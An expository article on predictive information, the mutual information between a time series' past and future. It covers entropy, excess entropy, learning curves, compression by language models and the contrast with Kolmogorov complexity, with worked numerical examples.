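# Predictive information: the mutual information between a time series' past and future, and its use in learning

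## How does information theory measure uncertainty?

Most of the information in a stream of data, such as daily temperatures or the letters of a book, is useless for predicting the rest of the stream. Predictive information measures how much is useful. It is the number of bits that the past of a time series carries about its future.

The theory of predictive information goes back mainly to *Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, 2001). The paper shows that as one observes a time series for longer, the share of the collected information that bears on the future shrinks toward zero. Its argument rests on a few quantities from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, which Claude Shannon founded in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948).

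### Entropy and mutual information

Shannon wanted a number for how uncertain one is about an outcome, given only the probabilities. He asked that it change smoothly with the probabilities, and that it grow with the number of outcomes when all are equally likely. He also asked that breaking one choice into two successive choices leave the total the same, with the second choice weighted by how often it comes up. Up to the choice of unit, only one formula meets these requirements, the *entropy*:

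$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

Here X is the uncertain quantity and p(x) is the probability that it takes the value x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. Shannon offered the derivation only to lend the definition some plausibility, and thought the real justification would lie in what people could do with the definition.

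The base of the logarithm sets the unit. Base 2 gives *bits*, a word Shannon credits to J. W. Tukey. Base e gives *nats*, which Shannon called natural units. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the fair coin's entropy is about 0.69 nats. Machine-learning papers often use nats, so readers may need to convert their values before comparing them with other results.

Now take an invented town where every day is either sunny or rainy, both equally common, and where each day repeats the weather of the day before with probability 0.9. Someone who has not looked out of the window faces 1 bit of uncertainty about tomorrow. Someone who has seen today's weather faces less, and the *conditional entropy* measures how much remains on average:

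$$H(X|Y) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 p(x|y)$$

The conditional entropy of tomorrow's weather given today's is 0.47 bits, the same as the entropy of the coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Shannon proved that, on average, knowing Y never raises the uncertainty about X, though a particular value of Y can. In a desert, for example, a dark cloud can leave a forecaster less sure about tomorrow than a clear sky would.

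The *mutual information* between two quantities is the drop in uncertainty about one that comes from knowing the other:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair taken together. In the town it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The second form treats X and Y alike, so mutual information is symmetric, and today's weather carries exactly as much information about tomorrow's as tomorrow's does about today's. This looks wrong at first, since reconstructing the past ought to be easier than predicting the future. Bialek and colleagues answer with a comparison: predicting is like answering a question, reconstructing is like guessing which question a given answer belongs to, and the guessing can be just as hard.

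Counting correct guesses can overstate the information received, as one of Shannon's examples shows. A line transmits 1,000 random binary digits a second, and noise flips one digit in a hundred. Although 990 digits a second arrive correct, the receiver does not know which digits are wrong, and this uncertainty reduces the rate by 81 bits a second, to 919. If the noise were total, half the digits would still arrive correct by chance, so counting them would give a rate of 500 bits a second for a line that transmits no information.

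The last of these quantities compares two sets of probabilities for the same outcomes. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of Q from P is

$$D(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

In the Kullback-Leibler divergence, P is usually the true distribution and Q is somebody's belief about it. S. Kullback and R. A. Leibler introduced the divergence to tell statistical populations apart, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone believes it is fair, the divergence is 0.53 bits per toss. If the coin is fair and someone believes it lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.74 bits. Because swapping P and Q changes the result, the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is infinite if Q gives zero probability to an outcome that can happen under P.

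Mutual information is a divergence between the true joint probabilities of X and Y and the probabilities they would have if they were independent. In the town, seeing today's weather changes the forecast for tomorrow from 50/50 to 90/10. The divergence between those two forecasts is the information gained, which is why the same 0.53 bits appeared earlier.

The *data processing inequality* states that no summary of the past can carry more information about the future than the past itself carries. This follows from Shannon's result. Someone who holds both the full past and a summary of it is at least as certain about the future as someone who holds only the summary. Since the summary comes from the past, it adds nothing when the full past is known. In the town, a forecaster who kept yesterday's weather but lost today's would have 0.32 bits about tomorrow instead of 0.53. One who kept only today's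 weather would have all 0.53 bits. A good summary can, however, make information much easier to use.

### Entropy of a time series

In this theory, a *time series* is a random process, meaning a sequence of uncertain quantities x₁, x₂, x₃, … with a probability for every stretch of values. Any recorded sequence is one sample from the process. A process is *stationary* if the probability of a stretch does not depend on when it begins. The weather in the invented town is stationary, but the weather in a real town with a rainy season is not, unless the starting date is chosen at random. Bialek and colleagues assume stationarity because they care about features of a signal that persist forever.

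In a *Markov process* the next value depends only on the present one, as with the town's weather. The definition extends to dependence on the last R values. Shannon used such processes to imitate English. When he chose letters independently and with equal probability, he got strings like XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ. Letting each letter depend on the two before it produced pronounceable strings like DEMONSTURES OF THE REPTAGIN.

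Many stationary processes have no such limit on how far back the dependence goes. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone picks one at random and tosses it forever. The tosses are independent given the coin, but nobody knows which coin it is, so every earlier toss is evidence about the next one.

The *block entropy* S(N) is the entropy of N consecutive observations taken together:

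$$S(N) = -\sum_{x_1,\dots,x_N} P(x_1,\dots,x_N)\,\log_2 P(x_1,\dots,x_N)$$

For the processes so far, in bits:

| Process | S(1) | S(2) | S(3) | Entropy rate h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| The town's weather | 1 | 1.47 | 1.94 | 0.47 |
| Coin from the bag | 1 | 1.68 | 2.27 | 0.47 |

The last column is the *entropy rate* h, the uncertainty per observation that remains no matter how much of the past is known. For the weather, the first day adds 1 bit and every later day adds 0.47. For the bag, the second toss adds 0.68 bits and the third adds 0.59, and the amount added by each toss falls toward 0.47 as the tosses reveal which coin it is.

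Shannon showed that one can reach h by two routes, either by dividing the block entropy by its length or by taking the entropy that one more observation adds:

$$h = \lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{S(N)}{N} = \lim_{N\to\infty} \big[S(N+1) - S(N)\big]$$

The second route reaches h faster. After ten days in the town, S(N)/N is still 0.52, whereas the entropy added by each day has been exactly 0.47 since the second day. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, prove that for any finite length, S(N)/N is at least as large as the entropy the last observation added, which is at least as large as h. An observer who stops at short blocks therefore overestimates the randomness of the source, mistaking the regularities they missed for noise.

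For the same reason, the entropy of single letters is a poor measure of uncertainty in text. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) rejects this measure for the output of language models (programs trained to continue text) because neighbouring letters and words depend on one another. It instead estimates the entropy rate from conditional entropies with longer and longer contexts.

All these quantities also depend on whose probabilities one uses. Shannon's example is the digits of π. Their entropy is zero for a machine that can compute them, so nobody needs to transmit them. For someone who knows only that the ten digits are equally frequent, each digit has an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

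### Why better prediction means shorter codes

Entropy also sets a lower limit on the average number of binary digits needed to encode a source's output exactly. Suppose a source independently produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A code could use two binary digits for every letter. Shannon's code writes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, and it averages 1.75 digits because the common letters get the shorter words. The entropy of the source is also 1.75 bits per letter, so no code that allows exact recovery can do better on average. In general, an efficient code gives an outcome of probability p a word of about log₂(1/p) digits. Shannon's later paper, *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), describes entropy this way, as the average number of binary digits per letter when a language is translated into binary as efficiently as possible.

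With a time series, the probabilities to use are those of the next observation given everything before it. The average cost of that observation, after N earlier ones, is the *code length*

$$l(N) = -\big\langle \log_2 P(x_{N+1}\,|\,x_1,\dots,x_N)\big\rangle = S(N+1) - S(N)$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over the process. A forecaster who puts a high probability on what then happens has little left to write down. In the bag example l(0) is 1 bit, l(1) is 0.68 and l(2) is 0.59, and the falling cost is a record of somebody learning which coin is in play.

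The A-to-D code works neatly because its probabilities are powers of one half. For other probabilities, the standard method is *arithmetic coding*. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes it step by step. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the predicted probabilities of the first symbol. It keeps the part that belongs to the symbol that occurred, divides that part according to the predictions for the second symbol, and continues. The width of the final interval equals the probability the predictor gave to the whole sequence, and the encoder sends a short binary number that identifies this interval. The receiver runs the same predictor, makes the same divisions and recovers the symbols.

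In the town, ten sunny days in a row leave an interval 0.19 wide, which ideally takes 2.4 bits to encode. Ten days of strict alternation would take about 31 bits, compared with 10 for a plain list, but that almost never happens. The average ideal length is S(10), or 5.2 bits. Rounding to whole digits adds at most 2 bits, however long the sequence is, so the length of the code depends almost entirely on the quality of the predictions, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes.

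Coding with the wrong probabilities increases the average code length by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predictor from the source. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, show that the expected length is at most the entropy of the source, plus this divergence, plus 2 bits. In the town example, coding each day as an independent fair coin takes 1 bit a day instead of 0.47, and the extra 0.53 bits is the divergence given earlier. Since the divergence is never negative, the average code length under any model is an upper bound on the true conditional entropy. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, use this to bound the entropy of real text with models whose probabilities are only approximately right.

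Language models are trained to minimize this same quantity. Their usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to each actual next token (a word or piece of a word), so lowering the loss is equivalent to shortening the code. Delétang and colleagues found that the compression program gzip reduced the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia dump to 32.3% of their original size, while the language model Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, reduced them to 8.9%. Another model, Chinchilla, was trained mainly on text but still compressed audio recordings to 16.4% of their size, against 30.3% for the dedicated audio format FLAC. These figures leave out the size of the model, which the receiver also needs to decode the data. With Llama 2's parameters included, the compressed Wikipedia data is about fourteen times the size of the original.

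Turning a compressor into a predictor is less reliable than turning a predictor into a compressor. One can treat a file that gzip shrinks to n bits as having probability 2⁻ⁿ and derive predictions for the next symbol, but predictors built this way have done poorly in practice. Mazor and colleagues offer an explanation. If a compressor preserves alphabetical order, so that earlier strings get earlier code words, one can efficiently turn it into a next-token predictor that wastes no more bits than the compressor did. Arithmetic coding has this property, but not all compressors do. Without it, the conversion can fail badly if one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. If they exist, an efficient program can compress some sources down to their entropy even though every efficient predictor wastes a number of bits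 proportional to the length of the text.

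## What is predictive information?

The predictive information I_pred(N, N′) of a stationary time series is the mutual information between the N observations before a given moment (the past) and the N′ observations after it (the future).

A forecast might give the temperature at noon tomorrow or the chance of rain at any time in the coming week. Bialek and colleagues treat all forecasts alike, because each can be computed from the same probability distribution over whole futures. The predictive information is the average number of bits by which knowing the past reduces the entropy of this distribution. By the data processing inequality, the past cannot carry more information than this about any single feature of the future.

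### From mutual information to block entropies

Someone who knows nothing of the past gives a particular future the probability P(future). Someone who knows the past gives it P(future | past). The predictive information is the average logarithm of the ratio:

$$I_{pred}(N,N') = \left\langle \log_2 \frac{P(\text{future}\,|\,\text{past})}{P(\text{future})} \right\rangle$$

Since P(future | past) equals P(past, future) divided by P(past), the logarithm splits into three terms:

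$$I_{pred}(N,N') = -\langle \log_2 P(\text{future})\rangle - \langle \log_2 P(\text{past})\rangle + \langle \log_2 P(\text{past},\text{future})\rangle$$

Each average is an entropy, up to its sign. The past is a block of N observations, so its entropy is S(N). The future is a block of N′ observations, and because the process is stationary its entropy is S(N′) wherever the cut falls. The two blocks touch, so together they make one unbroken block with entropy S(N+N′). Hence

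$$I_{pred}(N,N') = S(N) + S(N') - S(N+N')$$

In a process that is not stationary the mutual information still exists, but the three entropies depend on the date of the cut.

For the bag of two coins from the previous section, the formula gives 1 + 1 − 1.68 = 0.32 bits of information from one toss about the next, and 1 + 1.68 − 2.27 = 0.41 bits about the next two. As the future lengthens, this rises toward 0.53 bits, the information one toss gives about which coin was picked. Bialek and colleagues write I_pred(N) for the information that N past observations give about an endless future. If the past is also endless, this information is called the *excess entropy*. For the bag it is 1 bit, because an endless record reveals which of the two coins was picked.

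Swapping N and N′ leaves the formula unchanged, so the symmetry between predicting and reconstructing (or "postdicting") holds for blocks of any length. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) likewise lists the excess entropy among the quantities that do not depend on the direction of time. Ellison, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2009), in *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present*, prove the matching result for the entropy rate. In a block of length L, the uncertainty of the last observation given all the others is S(L) − S(L−1), and so is the uncertainty of the first. They also construct a stationary process in which a perfect forecaster and a perfect reconstructor need different amounts of memory. The predictive information is symmetric, so it does not reflect this difference.

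### Four worked values

N tosses of a fair coin have an entropy of N bits, so the mutual information between N tosses and the next N′ is N + N′ − (N + N′) = 0 bits for any N and N′. It is also zero for a biased coin, such as Crutchfield and Feldman's example, which lands on its favoured side 70% of the time and has an entropy of 0.88 bits per toss. Always betting on that side wins 70% of the time, and looking at earlier tosses does not improve those odds.

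Suppose a strictly alternating series is equally likely to be 010101… or 101010…. A block of any length has only two possible versions, so S(N) = 1 for every N, and the predictive information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. This bit is the phase. James, Ellison and Crutchfield (2011) note in *Anatomy of a Bit* that a single measurement reveals everything the series contains. For a repeating pattern of length p, the excess entropy is log₂ p, so a 16-symbol pattern carries 4 bits.

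The weather in the invented town is a two-state chain that switches with probability 0.1 at each step, and its block entropy is S(N) = 1 + 0.469(N − 1) bits. The terms in N and N′ cancel in the formula, leaving 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of predictive information, whatever the lengths of the past and future windows.

The coin, the alternating sequence and the weather are all two-state chains that differ only in q, the probability of switching states at each step. It is 0.5 for the fair coin, 1 for the alternating sequence and 0.1 for the weather. The predictive information is 1 bit minus the entropy of a coin with bias q. At q = 0.9 it is 0.531 bits, the same as at q = 0.1, because weather that nearly always changes is as predictable as weather that nearly always stays the same. At q = 0.01 it is 0.919 bits.

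**A Gaussian process in which neighbouring values correlate at 0.9.** Each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh bell-curve noise, scaled so that the values have a variance of 1. Given today's value, tomorrow's has a variance of only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. A Gaussian quantity with variance σ² has entropy ½ log₂(2πeσ²), so the uncertainty falls by

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-0.81) \approx 1.20 \text{ bits}$$

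Abdallah and Plumbley (2012) derive this formula, in nats, for any correlation in *Predictive Information Rate in Discrete-time Gaussian Processes*. With 1.20 bits of predictive information, knowing the past reduces the typical forecast error by a factor of 2^1.20, or about 2.3. A correlation of −0.9 gives the same value, and a correlation of 0.99 gives 2.83 bits.

### When one step of the past is enough

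The weather and the Gaussian process are both first-order Markov processes, where the next value depends only on the present one. In such a process the probability of a future, given the past, is a product of one-step probabilities:

$$P(\text{future}\,|\,\text{past}) = P(x_{N+1}|x_N)\,P(x_{N+2}|x_{N+1})\,P(x_{N+3}|x_{N+2})\cdots$$

Without the past, the product is the same except that its first factor is P(x_{N+1}). When one divides the two, every later factor cancels:

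$$I_{pred} = \left\langle \log_2 \frac{P(x_{N+1}|x_N)}{P(x_{N+1})} \right\rangle = S(1) - h$$

Only the last observation of the past and the first of the future remain.

Bialek and Tishby note in *Predictive Information* that this value can never exceed the entropy of a single observation, which in turn cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of states. A process gets near the limit only if its states persist or change in a regular way, because randomness in each transition lowers the value. Crutchfield and Feldman's "golden mean" process falls well short of the limit. It produces 0s and 1s with equal probability, except that a 1 always follows a 0. One observation has an entropy of 0.918 bits, the entropy rate is two thirds of a bit, and the predictive information is the difference, 0.25 bits.

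If the dependence reaches back R steps, the last R observations contain all the information the past has about the future, and the excess entropy is S(R) − Rh. Using fewer observations can be misleading. For example, in the repeating pattern 0011 with unknown phase, a 0 is equally likely to be followed by 0 or 1, so one symbol carries no information about the next. Two symbols determine the phase and therefore the entire future, so the excess entropy is 2 bits. For the bag of coins, no R is large enough to capture all the information.

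The current observation contains all of the past's information about the future only in a first-order Markov process. In any other process, some of that information is missing from the current observation, so a hidden internal state must carry it. James and colleagues therefore argue for building models with hidden states even when a list of observations seems to be all one has.

### Many names for one quantity

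Several groups arrived at the excess entropy from different directions. *Optimal Causal Inference* (Still, Crutchfield and Ellison, 2007) traces its names. Del Junco and Rahe studied it in 1979 as the convergence rate of the conditional entropy. Crutchfield and Packard called it excess entropy in 1983, Robert Shaw called it stored information in a 1984 book on the dripping faucet as a model of chaos, and Peter Grassberger called it effective measure complexity in 1986. Li used "past-future mutual information" in 1991, and Bialek and Tishby introduced "predictive information" in 1999. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, an overview of the field, says that people have rediscovered the quantity many times and describes "predictive information" as "perhaps the clearest" of its names.

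Grassberger was looking for a measure of complexity, and the existing candidates disappointed him. Grassberger (2012), in *Randomness, Information, and Complexity*, a reprint of lectures from 1989, explains that the best-known one, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a sequence, is for nearly all sequences from a random source just a measure of randomness. A string of coin tosses scores as high as anything can. He turned to how hard a sequence is to forecast. According to Bialek and Tishby, he took the slow approach of the entropy to its long-run behaviour as the sign of complexity. In the notation used here, his measure adds up the excess cost of every observation:

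$$E = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \big[\,l(n) - h\,\big]$$

For the bag, the terms are 0.53, 0.21, 0.12, 0.06 and so on, and they add up to 1 bit.

That is the same 1 bit as the mutual information between the endless past and the endless future. Crutchfield and Feldman prove that the two quantities are equal whenever the limits exist. They also call this quantity the "cost of amnesia", because an observer who has identified the coin and then forgets every toss will face 1 extra bit of uncertainty, spread over the coming tosses, while identifying the coin again.

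Bialek and Tishby call Grassberger's measure "almost equivalent" to theirs. One difference is the lengths of the past and future windows. Their 1999 paper gives both the same length T, so the predictive information is 2S(T) − S(2T), while their 2001 paper lets the lengths differ and then makes the future infinitely long. The choice of window lengths matters most when the excess entropy is infinite. I_pred(N) is still finite at each N, and how it grows with N gives information about the process that an infinite excess entropy does not.

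### Finite windows

Real data are finite, so people compute finite-window versions, which agree only in special cases. The table compares the town and the bag, which have the same entropy rate.

| Quantity, in bits | Formula | Town | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| One observation about the next | 2S(1) − S(2) | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| One observation about the endless future | S(1) − h | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Two observations about the next two | 2S(2) − S(4) | 0.53 | 0.56 |
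| Intercept estimate from blocks of four | S(4) − 4[S(4) − S(3)] | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Excess entropy | limit of long windows | 0.53 | 1 |

On a plot of block entropy against block length, the intercept estimate is the height at length zero of the straight line through the last two points. This height approaches the excess entropy as the blocks get longer.

Two published comparisons of the finite-window methods rank them in opposite orders because they hold different things fixed. Martius and Olbrich (2015), in *Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots*, fix the window length. They show that the mutual information between two windows of length m, which needs blocks of length 2m, is at least as large as the intercept estimate from blocks of length m. Crutchfield and Feldman fix the block length, and show that the intercept estimate is then at least as large as the mutual information,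 and closer to the true value. For the bag, with blocks of four tosses, the intercept estimate is 0.68 and the mutual information is 0.56. With blocks of only two tosses, the intercept estimate is 0.32, which is below the mutual information from blocks of four.

For a Markov process, definitions that use different window lengths agree once the windows cover the order of the process. Otherwise, a one-step measure can miss most or all of the predictive information, and it misses all of it for the repeating pattern 0011. Some work on robots still uses the one-step measure because it is the version that researchers can estimate and maximise while the robot is running.

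### The predictive information rate

A similar name belongs to a different quantity. Abdallah and Plumbley (2010), in *A measure of statistical complexity based on predictive information*, study the *predictive information rate*, the information that the present observation x_t gives about the future when the observer already knows the whole past:

$$b = I(x_t;\,\text{future}\,|\,\text{past}) = H(x_t|\text{past}) - H(x_t|\text{past},\text{future})$$

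In the town, someone who knows yesterday's weather has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about today's, and someone who also knows tomorrow's has 0.258. The rate is the difference, 0.211 bits a day. James and colleagues interpret this as dividing the fresh randomness in each observation into two parts. Of the 0.469 bits that are new in a day's weather, 0.211 matter for later days and the other 0.258 do not.

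The rate can be zero even when the predictive information is large. It is zero for the alternating sequence because the past already determines the phase. It is also zero for the coin drawn from the bag, because an infinite past identifies the coin and another toss adds no information about later tosses. For the Gaussian process the rate is ½ log₂(1 + 0.81), or 0.43 bits. As the correlation approaches 1, the rate rises only to half a bit, while the predictive information grows without limit.

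Abdallah and Plumbley found that the Markov chains with the highest predictive information rate are not those with the highest excess entropy. When the rate is high, the latest observations always matter for the next forecast, so an observer must keep watching. They also use the rate to dispute an argument by Bialek and colleagues, who hold that a measure of complexity should not depend on the coordinates in which the signal is recorded, and that it must therefore grow more slowly than the number of observations. The rate, added up over all observations, is also independent of coordinates, yet in an ordinary Markov chain it grows in proportion to their number. This objection is sound, but it shows only that independence of coordinates cannot single out the predictive information without some further requirement.

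### Why the value diverges for noiseless continuous systems

Suppose a clock hand turns at a known speed from an unknown starting point. If the dial has 360 marks and the hand moves a whole number of marks between observations, one reading determines every later one, and the predictive information is log₂ 360, or about 8.5 bits. With 3,600 marks it is about 11.8 bits. It grows without limit as more marks are added, so it is infinite if the hand's position is measured exactly.

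Martius and Olbrich work out the general case. They divide the space of possible states into boxes of side ε, the resolution of the measurement. A deterministic system settles onto a set of states called its *attractor*, which has dimension D (1 for the clock hand). Once blocks are long enough to pin down the state, the entropy of each contains the term D log₂(1/ε) once, however long the block is, because the first few observations locate the state and the later ones follow from it. The formula for predictive information adds two block entropies and subtracts a third, so one such term remains, and each halving of ε adds D bits to the predictive information. The same holds for chaotic systems, in which the entropy rate is positive but stops depending on ε once the boxes are small.

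If every observation instead contains fresh noise, each one contributes its own log₂(1/ε), so a block of N has N copies. The formula then gives N + N′ − (N + N′) = 0 copies, and the predictive information stays finite, as it did for the Gaussian process at 1.20 bits. Real instruments always have limited resolution or some noise, so measured values are always finite. For a nearly deterministic system, though, the value depends heavily on the instrument, and two values are comparable only at the same resolution. To compare the movements of robots, Martius and Olbrich split the excess entropy into a part that changes with the resolution and two parts that ideally do not, one for the information in the current state and one for the memory that reaches further back.

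## How does predictive information separate learnable structure from noise?

In every stationary process, fresh noise in each observation adds to the entropy of a block but cancels out of the predictive information, which measures how much there is to learn.

Suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, makes a coin that lands heads with that probability, and flips it 100 times. With the bag of two coins there was only one bit to learn, but here the probability of heads can take any value in that range, so more flips always improve the estimate a little further.

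### Splitting the entropy

Before the first flip, every number of heads from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and for any given number, so is every order of heads and tails. The number of heads contributes log₂ 101, or 6.7 bits, and the order contributes another 68.2 bits on average, so S(100) is 74.9 bits.

Someone who knew the bias would still be unsure about each flip. Averaged over all biases, that uncertainty is 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits per flip. This is the entropy rate h, which adds up to 72.1 bits over 100 flips. The other 2.74 bits are information about the bias.

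Any stationary process allows the same split:

$$S(N) = hN + S_1(N)$$

Physicists call a quantity *extensive* if it grows in proportion to the size of the system, as the entropy of a gas at fixed density grows with its volume. The term hN is extensive. S₁(N) is called the *subextensive entropy* because it grows more slowly than N, which follows from S(N)/N approaching h. It is never negative, because S(N) is the sum of the code lengths l(0), …, l(N−1), and none of these is below h.

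Putting the split into the formula for predictive information gives

$$I_{pred}(N,N') = [hN + S_1(N)] + [hN' + S_1(N')] - [h(N+N') + S_1(N+N')]$$

The extensive terms add up to hN + hN′ − h(N+N′) = 0, which leaves

$$I_{pred}(N,N') = S_1(N) + S_1(N') - S_1(N+N')$$

Now let the future N′ become endless. The difference S₁(N+N′) − S₁(N′) is the entropy, beyond h apiece, that N more observations add after N′ earlier ones. Each of those N contributions shrinks to zero as N′ grows, so the difference vanishes even if S₁ itself grows forever. Therefore

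$$I_{pred}(N) = S_1(N)$$

The first 100 flips of the coin carry 0.27 bits of information about the next flip, 2.25 bits about the next 100, and 2.74 bits about all future flips. An infinite sequence of flips would reveal the bias exactly, so 2.74 bits is also the information that the first 100 flips carry about the bias.

### The shrinking share

Dividing the predictive information by the total information gives the share that bears on the future:

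$$\frac{I_{pred}(N)}{S(N)} = \frac{S_1(N)}{hN + S_1(N)} \to 0$$

The numerator grows more slowly than N and the denominator grows like hN, so the ratio tends to zero. The coin gives these values, in bits:

| Flips seen | Total S(N) | Noise hN | About the bias S₁(N) | Share | Extra cost of the next flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 1.2 | 15% | 0.056 |
| 100 | 74.9 | 72.1 | 2.7 | 3.7% | 0.0070 |
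| 1,000 | 725.7 | 721.3 | 4.4 | 0.6% | 0.00072 |

Bialek and Tishby stated this result in their 1999 paper. In the longer 2001 paper, Bialek and colleagues call it a law of diminishing returns and report a senior colleague's remark that it is an argument for changing fields before becoming too expert. A lack of time to use the knowledge does not explain the diminishing returns, because the calculation assumes an endless future.

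Although the predictive share of the information falls, the amount learned keeps rising, from 1.2 bits after ten flips to 4.4 after a thousand. Ignoring most of the flips would lose information, since every flip is evidence about the bias. The result also requires a positive entropy rate h, which the papers leave implicit when they take the total to be about hN. In a strictly alternating series h is zero, and the whole record holds 1 bit, which is entirely predictive at any length.

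Bialek and colleagues go further and argue that nonpredictive information is useless to an organism, because acting takes time and only information about the moment of action can help. This seems right for an organism that has to anticipate one stream of signals. But the 72.1 bits can matter for purposes other than predicting the coin, since a bookmaker who took bets on each of the 100 flips needs the full record to pay out.

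### The universal learning curve

The last column of the table is the extra code length that a flip costs somebody who does not yet know the bias. Bialek and colleagues call this the *universal learning curve*:

$$\Lambda(N) = l(N) - h = S_1(N+1) - S_1(N) \approx \frac{dI_{pred}(N)}{dN}$$

The middle step holds because l(N) = S(N+1) − S(N), and subtracting h removes the extensive part. So the learning curve is the derivative of the predictive information, which is therefore the area under the curve. Somebody who encodes 100 flips while learning the bias uses 2.74 more bits, on average, than somebody who was told the bias at the start. The learner also gains an average of 2.74 bits of information about the bias from those flips.

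The shape of the curve for the coin comes from a short calculation. After N flips with k heads, the best forecast gives heads a probability of (k+1)/(N+2). For large N its squared error is about θ(1−θ)/N, where θ is the true bias. The Kullback–Leibler divergence that results from a small error in the forecast is the squared error divided by 2θ(1−θ) ln 2. The factors of θ(1−θ) cancel, so every bias gives

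$$\Lambda(N) \approx \frac{1}{2N\ln 2} = \frac{0.72}{N}\ \text{bits}$$

(This process's entropy rate is also 0.72, but only by coincidence.) Summing terms proportional to 1/N gives a logarithm, so the coin's predictive information grows like ½ log₂ N. This is the simplest case of a general law for models with a fixed number of unknown parameters.

Most learning curves plot errors, not bits, and in one common setting the two agree. Suppose the data are pairs (x, y), where y is an unknown function of x plus Gaussian noise of known variance σ², and the learner fits the function from N examples. If the fitted function is off by some amount, encoding the next y costs an extra (amount)²/(2σ² ln 2) bits. Turning this round gives the relation that Bialek and colleagues derive for large N:

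$$\frac{\text{mean squared error on new data}}{\sigma^2} \approx 1 + (2\ln 2)\,\Lambda(N)$$

The 1 is the noise, which no learner can remove. For a straight line, which has two unknowns, the error after 100 examples is about 2% above the noise floor, and the learning curve is at 0.014 bits per example. Any curve of squared error can be converted into bits in this way, and the area under the converted curve is the information the examples gave about the function.

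The code length l(N) also applies to language models, which predict better as they read further into a text, without any change to their weights. This ability is known as *in-context learning*. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) point out that a model with the lowest possible training loss must have an average loss at each position equal to l(N) for its training data. They trained transformers, the networks behind most language models, on sequences from small artificial sources, and the loss at each position converged to the predicted curve during training. For a biased coin that was the same in every sequence, the curve was flat because there was nothing left to learn in context. For the golden mean process, it reached its floor after one symbol. For a source that puts an even number of 1s between any two 0s, it fell exponentially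 toward its floor without reaching it.

### Why a random string is complex only in Kolmogorov's sense

Kolmogorov complexity, the measure that disappointed Grassberger, is the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence. A program for 100 heads in a row is a few symbols long. A program for 100 fair flips usually has to contain the flips, because there are too few short programs to cover every sequence. At most one sequence in 1,024 has a program of 90 bits or fewer. The predictive information is zero for both a two-headed coin and a coin known to be fair, since their flips have nothing to teach us. A coin of unknown bias does have something to learn, its bias, even though its Kolmogorov complexity, around 75 bits for 100 flips, is lower than the fair coin's.

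Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby make the same comparison between a constant output and a random one in *Complexity Through Nonextensivity*, and place complex processes between the two. They add that the average Kolmogorov complexity of a series follows its total entropy. The predictive share of that entropy shrinks as the record grows, so most of the shortest program for a long record encodes details that don't help with forecasting.

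The two measures also apply to different things. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints a particular string, while predictive information is a property of a source, which has probabilities for everything it might produce. "Flip a fair coin 100 times" is a short description of a source, even though most of the strings it produces have no short program. To calculate the predictive information in a single string, we first have to assume what other strings could have occurred in its place.

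### Information that no feasible learner can use

S₁(N) fails to measure how much a learner could find out when the data come from a pseudorandom generator. This program stretches a short random seed into a long stream of bits that no efficient test can tell from coin flips. Such programs exist if one-way functions do, and encryption relies on them.

Suppose a pseudorandom generator expands a 128-bit seed into a stream of a million bits. The seed determines the whole stream, so the stream's entropy is at most 128 bits. A past of a few hundred bits almost certainly fits only one seed, so it carries close to 128 bits of information about the future. By this measure, the stream offers far more to learn than the coin of unknown bias, which would need about 2²⁵⁷ flips to reach 128 bits. But to use the information, a forecaster has to find the seed. At a trillion seeds a second, searching all 2¹²⁸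 would take about 10¹⁹ years.

Kolmogorov complexity fails on this example too, because the million bits count as simple, with a complexity of 128 bits plus the length of the generator. As *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (2009) notes, gzip would rarely compress such a stream, and an observer with limited computing power would never discover that it is simple. Bialek and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that there may be no efficient algorithm for finding the model behind the data, but they set the matter aside.

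A milder form of the problem affects ordinary models as well as cryptographic generators. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) first bounds the loss from forecasting with only recent observations. If the past carries I bits about the future, a forecaster who looks only at the last ℓ observations, and knows how often each continuation follows them, loses at most I/ℓ bits per forecast on average. For a stationary process, this follows because the learning curve never rises and has total area I. A process driven by 1,000 hidden states has at most 10 bits of predictive information, so a window of 100 observations limits the average loss to 0.1 bits per forecast.

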